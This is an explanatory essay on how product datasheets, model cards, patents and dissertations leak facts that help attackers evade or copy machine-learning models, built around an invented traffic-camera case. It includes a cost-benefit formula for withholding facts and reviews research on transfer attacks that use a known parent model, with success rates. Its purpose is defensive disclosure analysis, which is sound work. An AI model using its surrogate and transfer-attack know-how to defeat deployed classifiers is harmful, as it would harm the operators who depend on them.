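# What datasheets and dissertations tell attackers about AI models, and how much to publish

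## The documents, the attacker and the argument for publishing less

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe them publicly in product datasheets, brochures, patents and technical reports, and some of their engineers do so in university dissertations. Buyers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents. An attacker, meaning someone who wants to make a working system fail or misbehave, or to copy it, can read them too. Security agencies have asked suppliers to take this into account since at least 2022.

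Suppose a firm sells roadside cameras that classify each vehicle they photograph as a car, van, bus or lorry. A city buys several hundred of them through a contractor to charge lorries for entering the centre. The firm's two-page datasheet lists the system's accuracy for each kind of vehicle, the image size it accepts and the public model it was built on. One of the firm's engineers has also written a doctoral dissertation about the work, and the university library has put it online. One chapter lists how many photographs the system was trained on, which roads and times of day they came from, and which free image collection filled the gaps. A haulier who owns forty lorries and resents the charge could find both documents in an afternoon.

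### What the firm built

A model of this sort is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. An algorithm runs labelled examples through the model (such as a photograph labelled "lorry"), measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines training similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The model's architecture is the layout of the calculations that use these parameters. After training, the firm deploys the model on new pictures.

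Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing, so the camera firm downloaded a general image model that another organisation had trained, then trained it further on its own photographs of traffic. This is called fine-tuning, and the original model is called the parent model. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the broader term "transfer learning" and lists its benefits as lower costs, shorter training and lower carbon emissions. It also warns that the new model can inherit characteristics from its parent, including weaknesses.

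### Who publishes and who pays

Four parties matter in the camera case. The maker of the parent model put it on the internet for anyone to use. The camera firm is the supplier. The contractor is the integrator, which mounts the cameras and connects them to the billing software. The city is the deployer, which runs the system and loses money when it mistakes a lorry for a van.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the roles differently. "Developers" create or adapt a model, so the term covers both the parent model's maker and the camera firm. "System operators" embed or deploy a model, on their own account or under contract, so the contractor and the city both qualify. The code also defines roles for end-users and those who control the data, and one organisation can hold several roles. A business that resells models without developing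 or deploying them probably falls outside the code. Real supply chains also have more than four links. Vendors often source training data, software, infrastructure, hardware and services from others, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out, and each component can bring its own vulnerabilities.

These roles do not determine who publishes and who is harmed. The camera firm published the datasheet, an engineer and a university produced the dissertation, and the parent model's documentation comes from people who have never heard of the city's lorry charge. The city bears the loss, though it has published nothing and may not know that the dissertation exists.

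### Two things called a datasheet

The camera firm's datasheet is a product datasheet, a supplier's short technical description for buyers, which may include nothing about data. A "datasheet for a dataset" is a structured document in which the makers of a dataset record how they collected it, what it contains and which uses suit it, whether or not the dataset is part of a product. The researchers who proposed these documents borrowed the word from electronics.

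A model card, a related document, is a structured public account of a model's purpose, origin, training, performance and limits. A data card does a similar job for a dataset. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, the revised version of the 2022 guidance, recommends that developers use both to keep track of what they have built, because good records help them respond when someone has tampered with a dataset or a model. The UK government also advises developers to give downstream operators documentation that covers the sources of the training data, the system's limitations and its potential failure modes. So the city should receive, for its own protection, much of what the haulier would like to read. Neither recommendation requires the developer to show the same material to everyone.

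### What an attacker might do

Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The haulier might fix a printed pattern to the rear doors of a lorry, hoping the cameras will class it as a van. NIST cites researchers who misled a road-sign classifier in a similar way, by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples so that the finished model makes more mistakes in general or fails only when a particular mark appears. For instance, the attacker could add mislabelled pictures to the free collection the camera firm used. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training process, but also notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers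 use.

In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy or to work out hidden properties such as its architecture or parameters. A competitor might want to sell the copy, while the haulier might want to practise attacks on it.

A surrogate model is a stand-in that the attacker trains or downloads to practise on and can examine from the inside. The haulier can test a change on the city's own cameras only by driving past and waiting for the bill, but with a surrogate on a home computer, he or she can calculate how each small change to a picture shifts the model's output.

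In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate model and then uses it against the real target. It works when the two models make the same mistakes. Different models often do, and NIST's survey of the research attributes this partly to separately trained models learning overlapping boundaries between one answer and another.

Some of these attacks happen outside the laboratory, and the recorded ones can be very crude. In the second half of 2020, according to NIST, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition step that several US state agencies were using. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In another case researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped,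 masked or blurred images; they had not used the optimisation methods that fill the research literature. A mask needs no datasheet. If published facts matter, they matter for the more laborious attacks, where the attacker has to know something about the model, and NIST accordingly sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge as well as by aim and method. (The 2025 taxonomy is still the current final edition. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November, with a focus on attacks on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.)

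### The NCSC's warning

In August 2022 the NCSC warned suppliers about publishing too much, under the heading "Minimise an adversary's knowledge". The core of the warning barely changed in the revised version, which a news item, DataGuidance's *UK*, dates to 22 May 2024. The NCSC says that "reconnaissance is often the first stage in an attack" (reconnaissance means gathering information about a target beforehand), and that publishing too much detail about a model's performance, architecture and training data can help an adversary develop attacks.

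Both versions use the parent model as an example. An attacker who knows which open-source model a developer fine-tuned can build a surrogate from the same parent and prepare an attack on it. The attack is then more likely to carry over to the developer's model because, according to the 2022 text, the two models share many properties. The revision adds an example involving large language models, the kind behind chatbots. An attacker who knows that a service runs on a variant of a certain open-source language model can use that knowledge to devise a transfer attack.

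The NCSC also accepts that sharing system designs, development processes and research findings can benefit everyone who uses machine learning, and it calls responsible disclosure after an attack good practice that is likely to improve security across the industry. The revision urges providers to follow international security principles that include "embracing radical transparency and accountability". The NCSC advises weighing the motive for publishing, whether marketing, academic publication or better security practice, against the protection of core details, and having someone review material before release. It asks developers to consider where a model may be used in future as well as where it is used now. This is relevant to the dissertation, since an engineer may describe a research prototype that becomes a product two years later. The NCSC also concedes that details of many models in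 operation may already be public, because machine learning grew out of academia, where sharing is customary.

The NCSC's warning is only modest evidence. The NCSC gives a plausible mechanism and, in the revision, cites two recorded cases in which attackers or researchers used public information, but it does not estimate how often publication leads to an attack or how much easier it makes one. It also writes as though the publisher and the victim were the same organisation. In the revision, it warns that a developer who reveals the parent model may make itself more vulnerable. In the camera case, the firm's disclosure makes the city more vulnerable, so a firm that followed the advice exactly and assessed only the risk to its own systems could approve the datasheet.

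An attacker may learn about a model by probing it as well as by reading about it. A later NCSC paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, lists reconnaissance among eight goals that attacks on models can serve.

### The argument in four premises

The NCSC gives advice and does not lay out a formal argument. A case for publishing less, applied to any particular fact about a model, needs four premises:

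1. The documents reveal specific facts about the model.
2. Those facts make attacks cheaper or likelier to succeed.
3. The attacker could not get the facts as cheaply elsewhere.
4. Withholding them costs less than it saves.

The argument for leaving the parent model's name out of the datasheet has three steps. First, the haulier finds the name in the datasheet, downloads the parent and uses it to prepare a pattern for the lorry doors. Second, without the datasheet the haulier would have to guess among many public models, or buy a camera and experiment. Third, the city's lost charges outweigh whatever the firm, its customers and everyone else would lose if the name were removed.

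A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack while the fact is public, *q* the chance once the supplier withholds it, *H* the harm a successful attack would do, and *C* the total cost of withholding. Withholding is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

If the documents do not contain the fact, or the fact is no use to an attacker, or the attacker can get it just as easily somewhere else, then *p* equals *q*. Withholding the fact then prevents no losses, so it is not justified if it harms buyers or researchers at all. If *p* and *q* differ, the size of the difference matters. For example, if naming the parent model raises the chance of a successful attack from 4 to 5 per cent, and such an attack would cost the city £2 million, then withholding the name avoids £20,000 in expected losses. These figures are invented, like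 the camera firm, but they show how someone can accept that a published fact helps attackers and still conclude that the supplier should publish it, if buyers and researchers would lose more than £20,000 without it.

The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The camera firm bears part of *C*, in sales lost to a competitor with a fuller datasheet, while the city bears most of *H*. The firm therefore has a reason to publish more than would be best for the two together. It might instead withhold facts the city needs, if that helps its business and it can use security as a respectable excuse. The following sections test the four premises, beginning with what the documents contain, and then discuss how a supplier might decide what to publish.

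## What datasheets, sales material and dissertations reveal about a model

The first premise is that the documents contain specific facts about the model. Testing it requires a list of the facts that can be known about a model, and researchers who study attacks on machine learning already have one.

### The four parts of an attacker's knowledge

The usual list comes from Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade or so. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, had already described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and Roli split the knowledge into four parts:

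- *D*, the training data, meaning the examples and their labels
- *X*, the features, meaning the properties of an input that the model works from (for most image models, the pixels)
- *f*, the learning algorithm, which includes the kind of model, its architecture and the measure of error that training tries to reduce
- *w*, the parameters that come out of training, together with the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses beforehand, such as how far each adjustment moves the parameters

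An attacker's knowledge can be written as the set (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*), with a hat on any part for which the attacker has only a substitute. For example, *D̂* is a dataset the attacker collected from a similar source.

An attacker with perfect knowledge, the white-box case, has all four parts. Researchers assume this case when they want to know the worst that could happen to a system. With limited knowledge, the grey-box case, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker gathers a substitute dataset *D̂*, perhaps labels it with the target's outputs, and trains a surrogate model on it to estimate the parameters, which gives (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*). An attacker who must also guess the algorithm has (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*). With zero knowledge, the black-box case, the attacker has only estimates of all four parts and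 relies on sending the model inputs and observing its outputs.

Biggio and Roli add that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows a little about the model. Anyone attacking a model that tells animals apart knows that it works from pixels and that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. The haulier likewise knows, before opening any document, that the camera firm trained its model on photographs of vehicles, including lorries. A document supports the first premise only if it adds to that knowledge.

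Documents more often describe a part of a model than contain it, so it helps to grade how much an attacker knows about each part. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who know the training data as the developer prepared it, those who know the raw data but not how it was prepared, and those who know only its statistical properties. An attacker can also know which algorithm the developer used but not the hyperparameters.

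### What each kind of document gives away

The table shows what eight kinds of document usually reveal about a model. The entries are judgements based on each document's purpose and readership, and individual documents vary widely.

| Document | Training data (*D*) | Features (*X*) | Algorithm (*f*) | Parameters and settings (*w*) | Other useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product datasheet | Rarely anything | Input size and format | Sometimes the parent model | Nothing directly | Accuracy, hardware |
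| Sales case study | Occasionally, if the customer supplied data | Little | Little | Nothing | Who runs the system, and where |
| Patent | Kinds of data, seldom the dataset | Often detailed | Often detailed, with many alternatives | Rarely | Problems the invention addresses |
| Conference talk | Rough size and origin | Often | Usually in outline | Rarely | Difficulties the team met |
| Technical blog | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, with software tools | Sometimes a few settings | How the firm uses the model |
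| Model card and tags | Sometimes names datasets | Usually | Usually, often with the parent | For an open model, a link to the file | Limitations, test results |
| Technical report | Summary, sometimes withheld | Usually | Varies by supplier | Some settings | Extensive test results |
| Dissertation | Size, sources, collection, exclusions | Full, with preparation steps | Full, with rejected options | Most settings, rarely the parameters | Failures and their causes |

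Buyers read a datasheet to find out whether a product fits their equipment and how often it makes mistakes. The input size belongs to *X*, but accuracy is not in any of the four parts. The NCSC still includes performance among the details that can help an adversary. If the camera firm claims 99 per cent accuracy for buses and 91 per cent for vans, the haulier gets a hint about which vehicles the model already confuses, without attacking the model.

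A sales case study usually contains little about the model, but it names the customer. The haulier needs to know who runs the model and where, which (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*) does not record, to connect the product to a particular system. A logo on the camera housing would also make that connection. Privacy policies are easier to overlook. In 2022 the NCSC included them, alongside marketing and academic papers, among the material that a supplier might review before release. A privacy policy may reveal that the supplier keeps customers' pictures for further training, which is a fact about *D*.

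Patents tend to describe *X* and *f* in detail because patent law generally requires applicants to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Patent lawyers also try to cover as many variants as they can, so a patent may list five kinds of neural network without identifying which one the firm sells, if any.

Engineers write blogs and give talks for other engineers. Technical blogs are likely to contain more practical detail than papers, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. They are likely to name the software frameworks in use and may reveal something about how other programs connect to the model.

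Technical reports are the least predictable. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models of late 2025. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests. Google's would have been more useful to an attacker who wanted *D* and *f*.

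### What researchers have counted

Model cards are easy to study in bulk because so many are on one site, Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models there and found that 67 per cent had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. Alongside each card, the site keeps a short structured record with tags, and one type of tag names the parent of a fine-tuned model. An attacker can use a simple program to collect these tags without reading the cards.

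*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a parent-model tag on only 29.6 per cent of 1,922,385 models and a training-dataset tag on only 7.1 per cent. The share of fine-tuned models with a parent-model tag must be higher than 29.6 per cent, because some of the untagged models were trained from scratch and have no parent.

A derived model's card may name its parent even when the tag is left out. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) examined a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built from Hugging Face data, in which one task is to identify a derived model's parent. Reading the model's card, with no training, did almost as well as the best method the benchmark's makers had reported. Cards were less useful to an attacker in an older study, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which found that about 60 per cent of some 800,000 models had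 no card or a card with nothing useful about the model's origins. A manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half of the remainder named the immediate parent, and the others often gave only the original ancestor. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models in the benchmark's task all had a recorded parent and their makers may have been more careful than most.

The cards seem to document *f* better than *D*. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards and found that more than 90 per cent covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. A card of the median length, 238 words, has little room for all three, so their sample probably leaned towards well-documented models. On data, *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, reports that 30.1 per cent of completed limitations sections dealt with problems in the data, such as bias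 or narrow coverage. Developers write these passages to warn users, but attackers can also learn from them which cases the developer had too few examples of.

A model derived from another also tends to have less documentation than its parent. Laufer and colleagues found that the parent's card was on average about twice as long, and that about 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An attacker will therefore often find the fullest account of a derived model in its parent's documentation.

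All these figures describe cards on one site, mostly for models that anyone can download. The table's entries for dissertations, patents, product datasheets and sales material are not based on comparable counts.

### Why dissertations tend to say more

A conference paper's main text is usually limited to eight or nine pages, though the paper can also have an appendix. A dissertation can run to 200 pages, and its examiners have to judge whether the candidate did the work properly. Unlike a company's marketing department writing a datasheet, the candidate therefore has good reason to include the full table of hyperparameters and a data appendix, with the number of examples from each source and the reasons for discarding some.

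A dissertation may also have a chapter on methods that failed, which a paper would leave out. Each failure lets an attacker rule out an option for *f*, and the explanation may identify inputs that the model handles badly. If the camera firm's engineer wrote a chapter about a partly successful attempt to reduce confusion between large vans and small lorries at dusk, that chapter is more useful to the haulier than the final accuracy figure.

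Many doctoral candidates in engineering work for a company or use its data, so their dissertations often address commercial problems. MITRE notes that an adversary can search for publications by the victim's employees. In the camera case, the search would have to start with the city's supplier, because the engineer works there and has no connection with the city.

Some dissertations add little to the candidate's published papers, because some universities accept a collection of those papers with an introduction and a conclusion. A company may also have asked the candidate to remove details before submission.

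### MITRE's reconnaissance techniques and their ratings

MITRE classes this kind of reading as reconnaissance. One technique, "Search Open Technical Databases", has separate entries for journals and conference proceedings, pre-print repositories (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) and technical blogs. Another, "Search Victim-Owned Websites", covers technical details an organisation publishes about its own products, which would include most datasheets and case studies. Dissertations and patents have no entries of their own and fit best under "Search Open Technical Databases".

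Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means that the technique has been shown to work in research. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which an authorised team plays the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since added a filter for sorting techniques by rating and moved to monthly releases. The ratings may therefore change quickly.

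In the July 2026 data, MITRE rates searching open technical databases, pre-print repositories and victim-owned websites as Demonstrated, and searching journals and technical blogs as only Feasible. The difference probably reflects where the people in the recorded exercises happened to find their material. MITRE points out that the same paper often appears both in a journal and as a pre-print, so the ratings do not show that pre-prints are more useful to attackers. They also do not measure how much the reading contributed to an attack's success.

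Active scanning, in which the attacker probes the target's systems directly, has reached Realized, but none of these reading techniques has. One explanation is that real attackers seldom bother with papers, which would fit the crude masks and cropped images in NIST's examples. Another is that reading, unlike scanning, leaves no traces in the victim's logs. MITRE observes that an organisation hosting its own files may get some information about who has accessed them, but the city hosts neither the datasheet nor the dissertation, so it would have no way of knowing that the haulier had read them, even after a successful attack.

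### The camera firm's model, part by part

The datasheet alone tells the haulier the image size and the parent model's name. The haulier then knows *X*, except for any cropping or sharpening that the camera does first. The parent's name also reveals most of *f*, because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's architecture. The final layer is an exception, since the firm needs answers for four kinds of vehicle and the parent may have been built to recognise a thousand kinds of object. The haulier still has only the training data he or she can collect, so *D* remains *D̂*.

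The parameters are harder to classify. In Biggio and Roli's notation an attacker either has *w* or estimates it, but fine-tuning starts from numbers that anyone can download. Let *w*₀ be the parent's parameters and Δ the change that the camera firm's training made to them. For the layers that the two models share,

*w* = *w*₀ + Δ.

The haulier has *w*₀ exactly but not Δ. This is limited knowledge, (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*), with an unusually good starting point for *ŵ*. Without the single line in the two-page datasheet that reveals the architecture, the haulier would have had to guess that too, giving *f̂* instead of *f*.

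The dissertation mostly adds to *D*. The haulier can download the free image collection that filled the gaps, and this is part of the raw training data if nobody has changed the collection since. The haulier also learns how many photographs of the firm's own there were, and which roads and times of day they came from. On Bitton and colleagues' scale, this counts as knowing statistical properties, and it is enough to go out and take similar pictures. If the dissertation has a table of hyperparameters, the haulier can repeat the training with the firm's settings. The result would still be an estimate, because the firm's own photographs are missing.

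After the haulier has read all these documents, its knowledge is still written (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*), the same as after the datasheet. The notation records which parts the attacker has but not how good the substitutes are, so it leaves out most of what the dissertation contributed. A supplier that classified its documents only as white-box, grey-box or black-box would wrongly conclude that the dissertation added nothing.

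Neither document contains the model's final parameters. A model of this kind has millions of parameters, which would normally leave a company as a file. MITRE treats collecting public files, including datasets, configurations and models, as a separate technique and rates it Realized.

### When the published model is not the deployed one

The engineer's dissertation may not describe the model in the city's cameras, although the haulier has so far assumed that it does. Bitton and colleagues compared typical research work with typical production work, using the machine learning platforms of Uber and Google as references. In research, a data scientist usually runs each step by hand on a fixed dataset and a single computer, then gives the engineering team a trained model and a report. In production, new data keep arriving and their patterns change. Automated systems check the data, retrain the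 model frequently and compare each version with the previous one before using it.

The four parts therefore go out of date at different speeds. The trained parameters change with the first retraining. The dissertation's description of *D* becomes incomplete as the firm adds pictures from new cities, although the original photographs may well remain in the set. The architecture and image size probably last longer, because the cameras are already installed and their chips can run only certain models. If the firm starts each retraining from the same parent, *w*₀ does not change. The datasheet is far shorter than the dissertation, but it may be the better source on the deployed model because the firm has a commercial reason to update it with each version of the product.

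Uber and Google are unusual, however. A small supplier might train a model once and keep it in use for five years, or turn an employee's research prototype into a product with few changes. Even the detailed tables in the dissertation could then still be accurate.

The uncertainty reduces what a published fact is worth to an attacker. In the earlier formula, *p* − *q* was the rise in the chance of a successful attack when a fact is public. Suppose that this rise occurs only if the fact is still true of the deployed model, that an outdated fact neither helps nor hinders the attacker, and that *r* is the chance that the fact is still true. The expected benefit of withholding is then

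*r* × (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

In the invented example, withholding the parent's name avoided £20,000 in expected losses. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that the firm still uses that parent, the figure falls to £12,000. An outdated fact could also lead the haulier to prepare an attack on the wrong model, which would lower the figure further. The camera firm can estimate *r* better than anyone else because it knows which model its cameras run. The haulier has to guess, and so does the city unless its contract entitles it to ask.

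## How knowing the parent model, architecture or training data helps an attack

The second premise is that the facts in the documents make attacks easier to carry out or more likely to succeed. For evasion, they help mainly by letting the attacker build a better surrogate, so the premise depends on how much better an attack works when the surrogate and the target have something in common. There is a short piece of theory about this and, since 2025, several large experiments.

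### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An image model receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error, called the loss. An attacker can instead leave the parameters alone and change the picture to increase the loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the picture rises, so the attacker can use it to find the small change that does the most damage.

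The haulier has this arrow only for the surrogate, so he or she changes the picture along it and hopes the target's arrow points roughly the same way. It often does if the two models rely on the same cues. If both tell lorries from vans partly by the height of the rear doors, a pattern that disguises the height will mislead both. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) proves that damaging directions shared between models exist for linear classifiers and for a basic kind of two-layer neural network.

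### How much damage carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the picture of two arrows into a formula. The symbols are:

- *x*, the original picture, and *δ*, the change the attacker makes to it
- *ε*, the largest size of change allowed, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers
- ℓ(*x*), the target's loss on the picture
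- *g*, the gradient of the target's loss, and *ĝ*, the gradient of the surrogate's loss
- ‖*g*‖, the length of the arrow *g*, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes
- *θ*, the angle between *g* and *ĝ*

For a small change, the target's loss rises almost in a straight line:

ℓ(*x* + *δ*) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + *δ* · *g*.

The dot means multiplying each number in *δ* by the matching number in *g* and adding up the results. The attacker would like to make *δ* · *g* as large as possible but does not know *g*, so he or she maximises *δ* · *ĝ* instead. The best change of size *ε* points straight along the surrogate's arrow:

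*δ* = *ε* *ĝ* / ‖*ĝ*‖.

Putting this into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss as *ε* (*ĝ* · *g*) / ‖*ĝ*‖. Since *ĝ* · *g* equals ‖*ĝ*‖ ‖*g*‖ cos *θ*, the surrogate's length cancels out, leaving

rise in loss ≈ *ε* ‖*g*‖ × cos *θ*.

An attacker with full access to the target would use *g* itself. The angle would then be zero and the cosine 1, so *ε* ‖*g*‖ is the most damage a change of this size can do. The cosine is the fraction of that damage achieved with the surrogate. The attacker's choice of surrogate affects only the cosine, because ‖*g*‖ is a property of the target.

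Suppose the city's camera chooses only between "lorry" and "van", and is 82 per cent sure that an unaltered picture shows a lorry. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is then 0.2. Let *ε* be 0.5 and ‖*g*‖ be 2, so that the greatest possible rise in the loss is 1. These numbers and the cosines below are invented.

| Surrogate | Cosine | Rise in loss | New loss | Probability of "lorry" |
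|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Model with the same parent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 45% |
| The target itself | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 30% |

The same-parent surrogate does three times as much damage as the unrelated one, and in this example that difference decides whether the lorry passes as a van. The haulier could also make up for a poor surrogate with a larger change. Bringing the camera down to 50 per cent would take an *ε* of about 0.41 with the same-parent surrogate and 1.23 with the unrelated one. Whether the difference matters depends on how conspicuous a pattern the haulier is willing to put on the lorry.

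A cosine of 0.2 is large for arrows made up of 150,000 numbers, because two pointing in random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Even the unrelated model in the example therefore shares a good deal with the target, if only because both have learned to recognise vehicles.

Demontis and colleagues measured cosines for models that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, using five learning methods, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.88 and had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of the full-access damage that an attack achieved. In a second test, on a detector of malicious Android apps, the correlation was 0.69, so the theory is a good but incomplete guide. It assumes small changes and a loss that rises steadily. The attacker also cannot calculate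 the cosine in advance without knowing *g*.

Their measurements also show that using the same method does not guarantee a good surrogate. Two complex linear classifiers of the same type, trained on different digits, had a cosine of only 0.14, while two simpler versions reached 0.88. Complex models tend to pick up quirks of their training examples, which another model will not share.

### What the parent's name is worth

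A shared parent should raise the cosine because part of the calculation is the same in both models. The size of that part depends on the fine-tuning. A developer can freeze the early layers, which keeps them as they were in the parent, and train only the later ones. A frozen layer has Δ = 0 in *w* = *w*₀ + Δ, so an attacker who downloads the parent has that layer's exact parameters.

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) based an early attack on this fact. Each layer of such a network receives only the previous layer's output. If an altered picture of one person produces the same numbers at the last frozen layer as a picture of someone else, the later layers cannot tell the two apart, however the developer trained them. The attacker can search for such an alteration using only the parent model. Wang and colleagues tried this on four fine-tuned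 models, keeping the changes too small to notice.

| Task | Frozen layers | Success at forcing a chosen wrong answer | Success at forcing any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Knowing the parent model helped an attacker when the developer had changed little of it, but was almost useless for producing a particular wrong answer if the developer had retrained everything. The attack's 100 per cent success on the iris model is weak evidence of the parent's value, because that model was so sensitive to noise that nearly any change confused it. Knowing how many layers were frozen also mattered, since success on faces fell to 1.2 per cent when the attack aimed at the tenth layer or an earlier one.

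Knowing the parent model was also little use without a suitable method. When Wang and colleagues made pictures using a standard attack on the parent's own answers, fewer than 0.3 per cent of them fooled the fine-tuned models. Later researchers found methods that need less information. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the target's classes and lowered one image classifier's accuracy by more than 40 per cent. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) describes an attack on models fine-tuned from Segment Anything, a public model that outlines objects in pictures. The attacker doesn't need to know the fine-tuned models' task or data.

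The camera firm probably falls between Wang and colleagues' extremes. Their traffic-sign model was 62.5 per cent accurate when they retrained only the last layer and 96.2 per cent accurate when they retrained six layers. A firm whose pictures look unlike those the parent was trained on therefore has a good commercial reason to retrain more of the model, which also makes the parent's name less useful to an attacker.

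*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 352 models trained from 21 public parents and about 20,000 tests between models that shared a parent. The researchers varied what the attacker knew about the fine-tuning. Not knowing whether the developer had retrained the whole model or only new final layers weakened the attack most, followed by not knowing the dataset. Knowing the number of new final layers hardly mattered. When the developer had retrained the whole target model, attacks from fine-tuned surrogates became much weaker, and knowing the other details made almost no difference.

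Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that used only the parent and altered the picture to push the parent's internal representation of it away from the original. It worked better than almost all the attacks that used fine-tuned surrogates, including against fully retrained targets. This may not contradict the flower result, because any wrong answer counted as a success, and Wang and colleagues still had a 37 per cent success rate on that measure.

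The paper's experiment shows that an attacker who already has the parent model gains little from also knowing the rest of the training details. The paper draws a broader conclusion, that having the parent's parameters helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about the training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the surrogates that stood for "everything else" were fine-tuned from the same parent as their targets, so the attacker had the parent in both cases. The paper's comparison with attacks that only query the target also favors attacks that use the parent, because it allowed the query-only attacks ten queries per picture, and they typically use between 1,000 and 100,000.

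More recently, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked three detectors of AI-generated images, each built by freezing a public parent model and training a small classifier on top. Using the parent but not the classifier, the attack fooled the detectors on 100, 99 and 56 per cent of the images they had correctly classified, compared with 100, 100 and 62 per cent with full access. The attacker also had the detectors' training data in this comparison, so it does not show the effect of knowing the parent alone, although the paper also reports high success in several tests with different data. An older method using the same parent reached only 50, 51 and 28 per cent. How much a published fact helps an attacker therefore depends on the attack methods available, and a supplier that judged the parent's name harmless in 2020 might need to reconsider.

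### Separating architecture from pretraining

None of these experiments compares a surrogate that shares the target's parent with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. The closest study is *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, September 2026). The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (the training that produces the parent) and five sets of fake images. They prepared two attacks on each detector and tried them on all the others, which gave 3,540 pairs per attack. They compared pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other characteristics fixed.

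The first attack, AutoAttack, is a standard bundle of methods. The second, CW-EOT, prepares a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. The table shows the increase in success rate, in percentage points, from sharing each characteristic.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
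| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large compared with the average success rates across all surrogates, which were 7.2 per cent for AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent for CW-EOT. A parent's name normally reveals both the architecture and the pretraining, which have the two largest effects in the first column and two of the three largest in the second. The study does not report the combined effect of sharing both, and adding the two effects together could overstate it because they may overlap.

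The haulier's problem seems closer to the second column, because a pattern on a lorry has to work from several angles and distances, as CW-EOT changes are designed to do on a small scale. On those figures, knowing the parent's pretraining and the firm's training data helps an attacker more than knowing the architecture, whereas a supplier who looked only at the AutoAttack results would worry mostly about the architecture.

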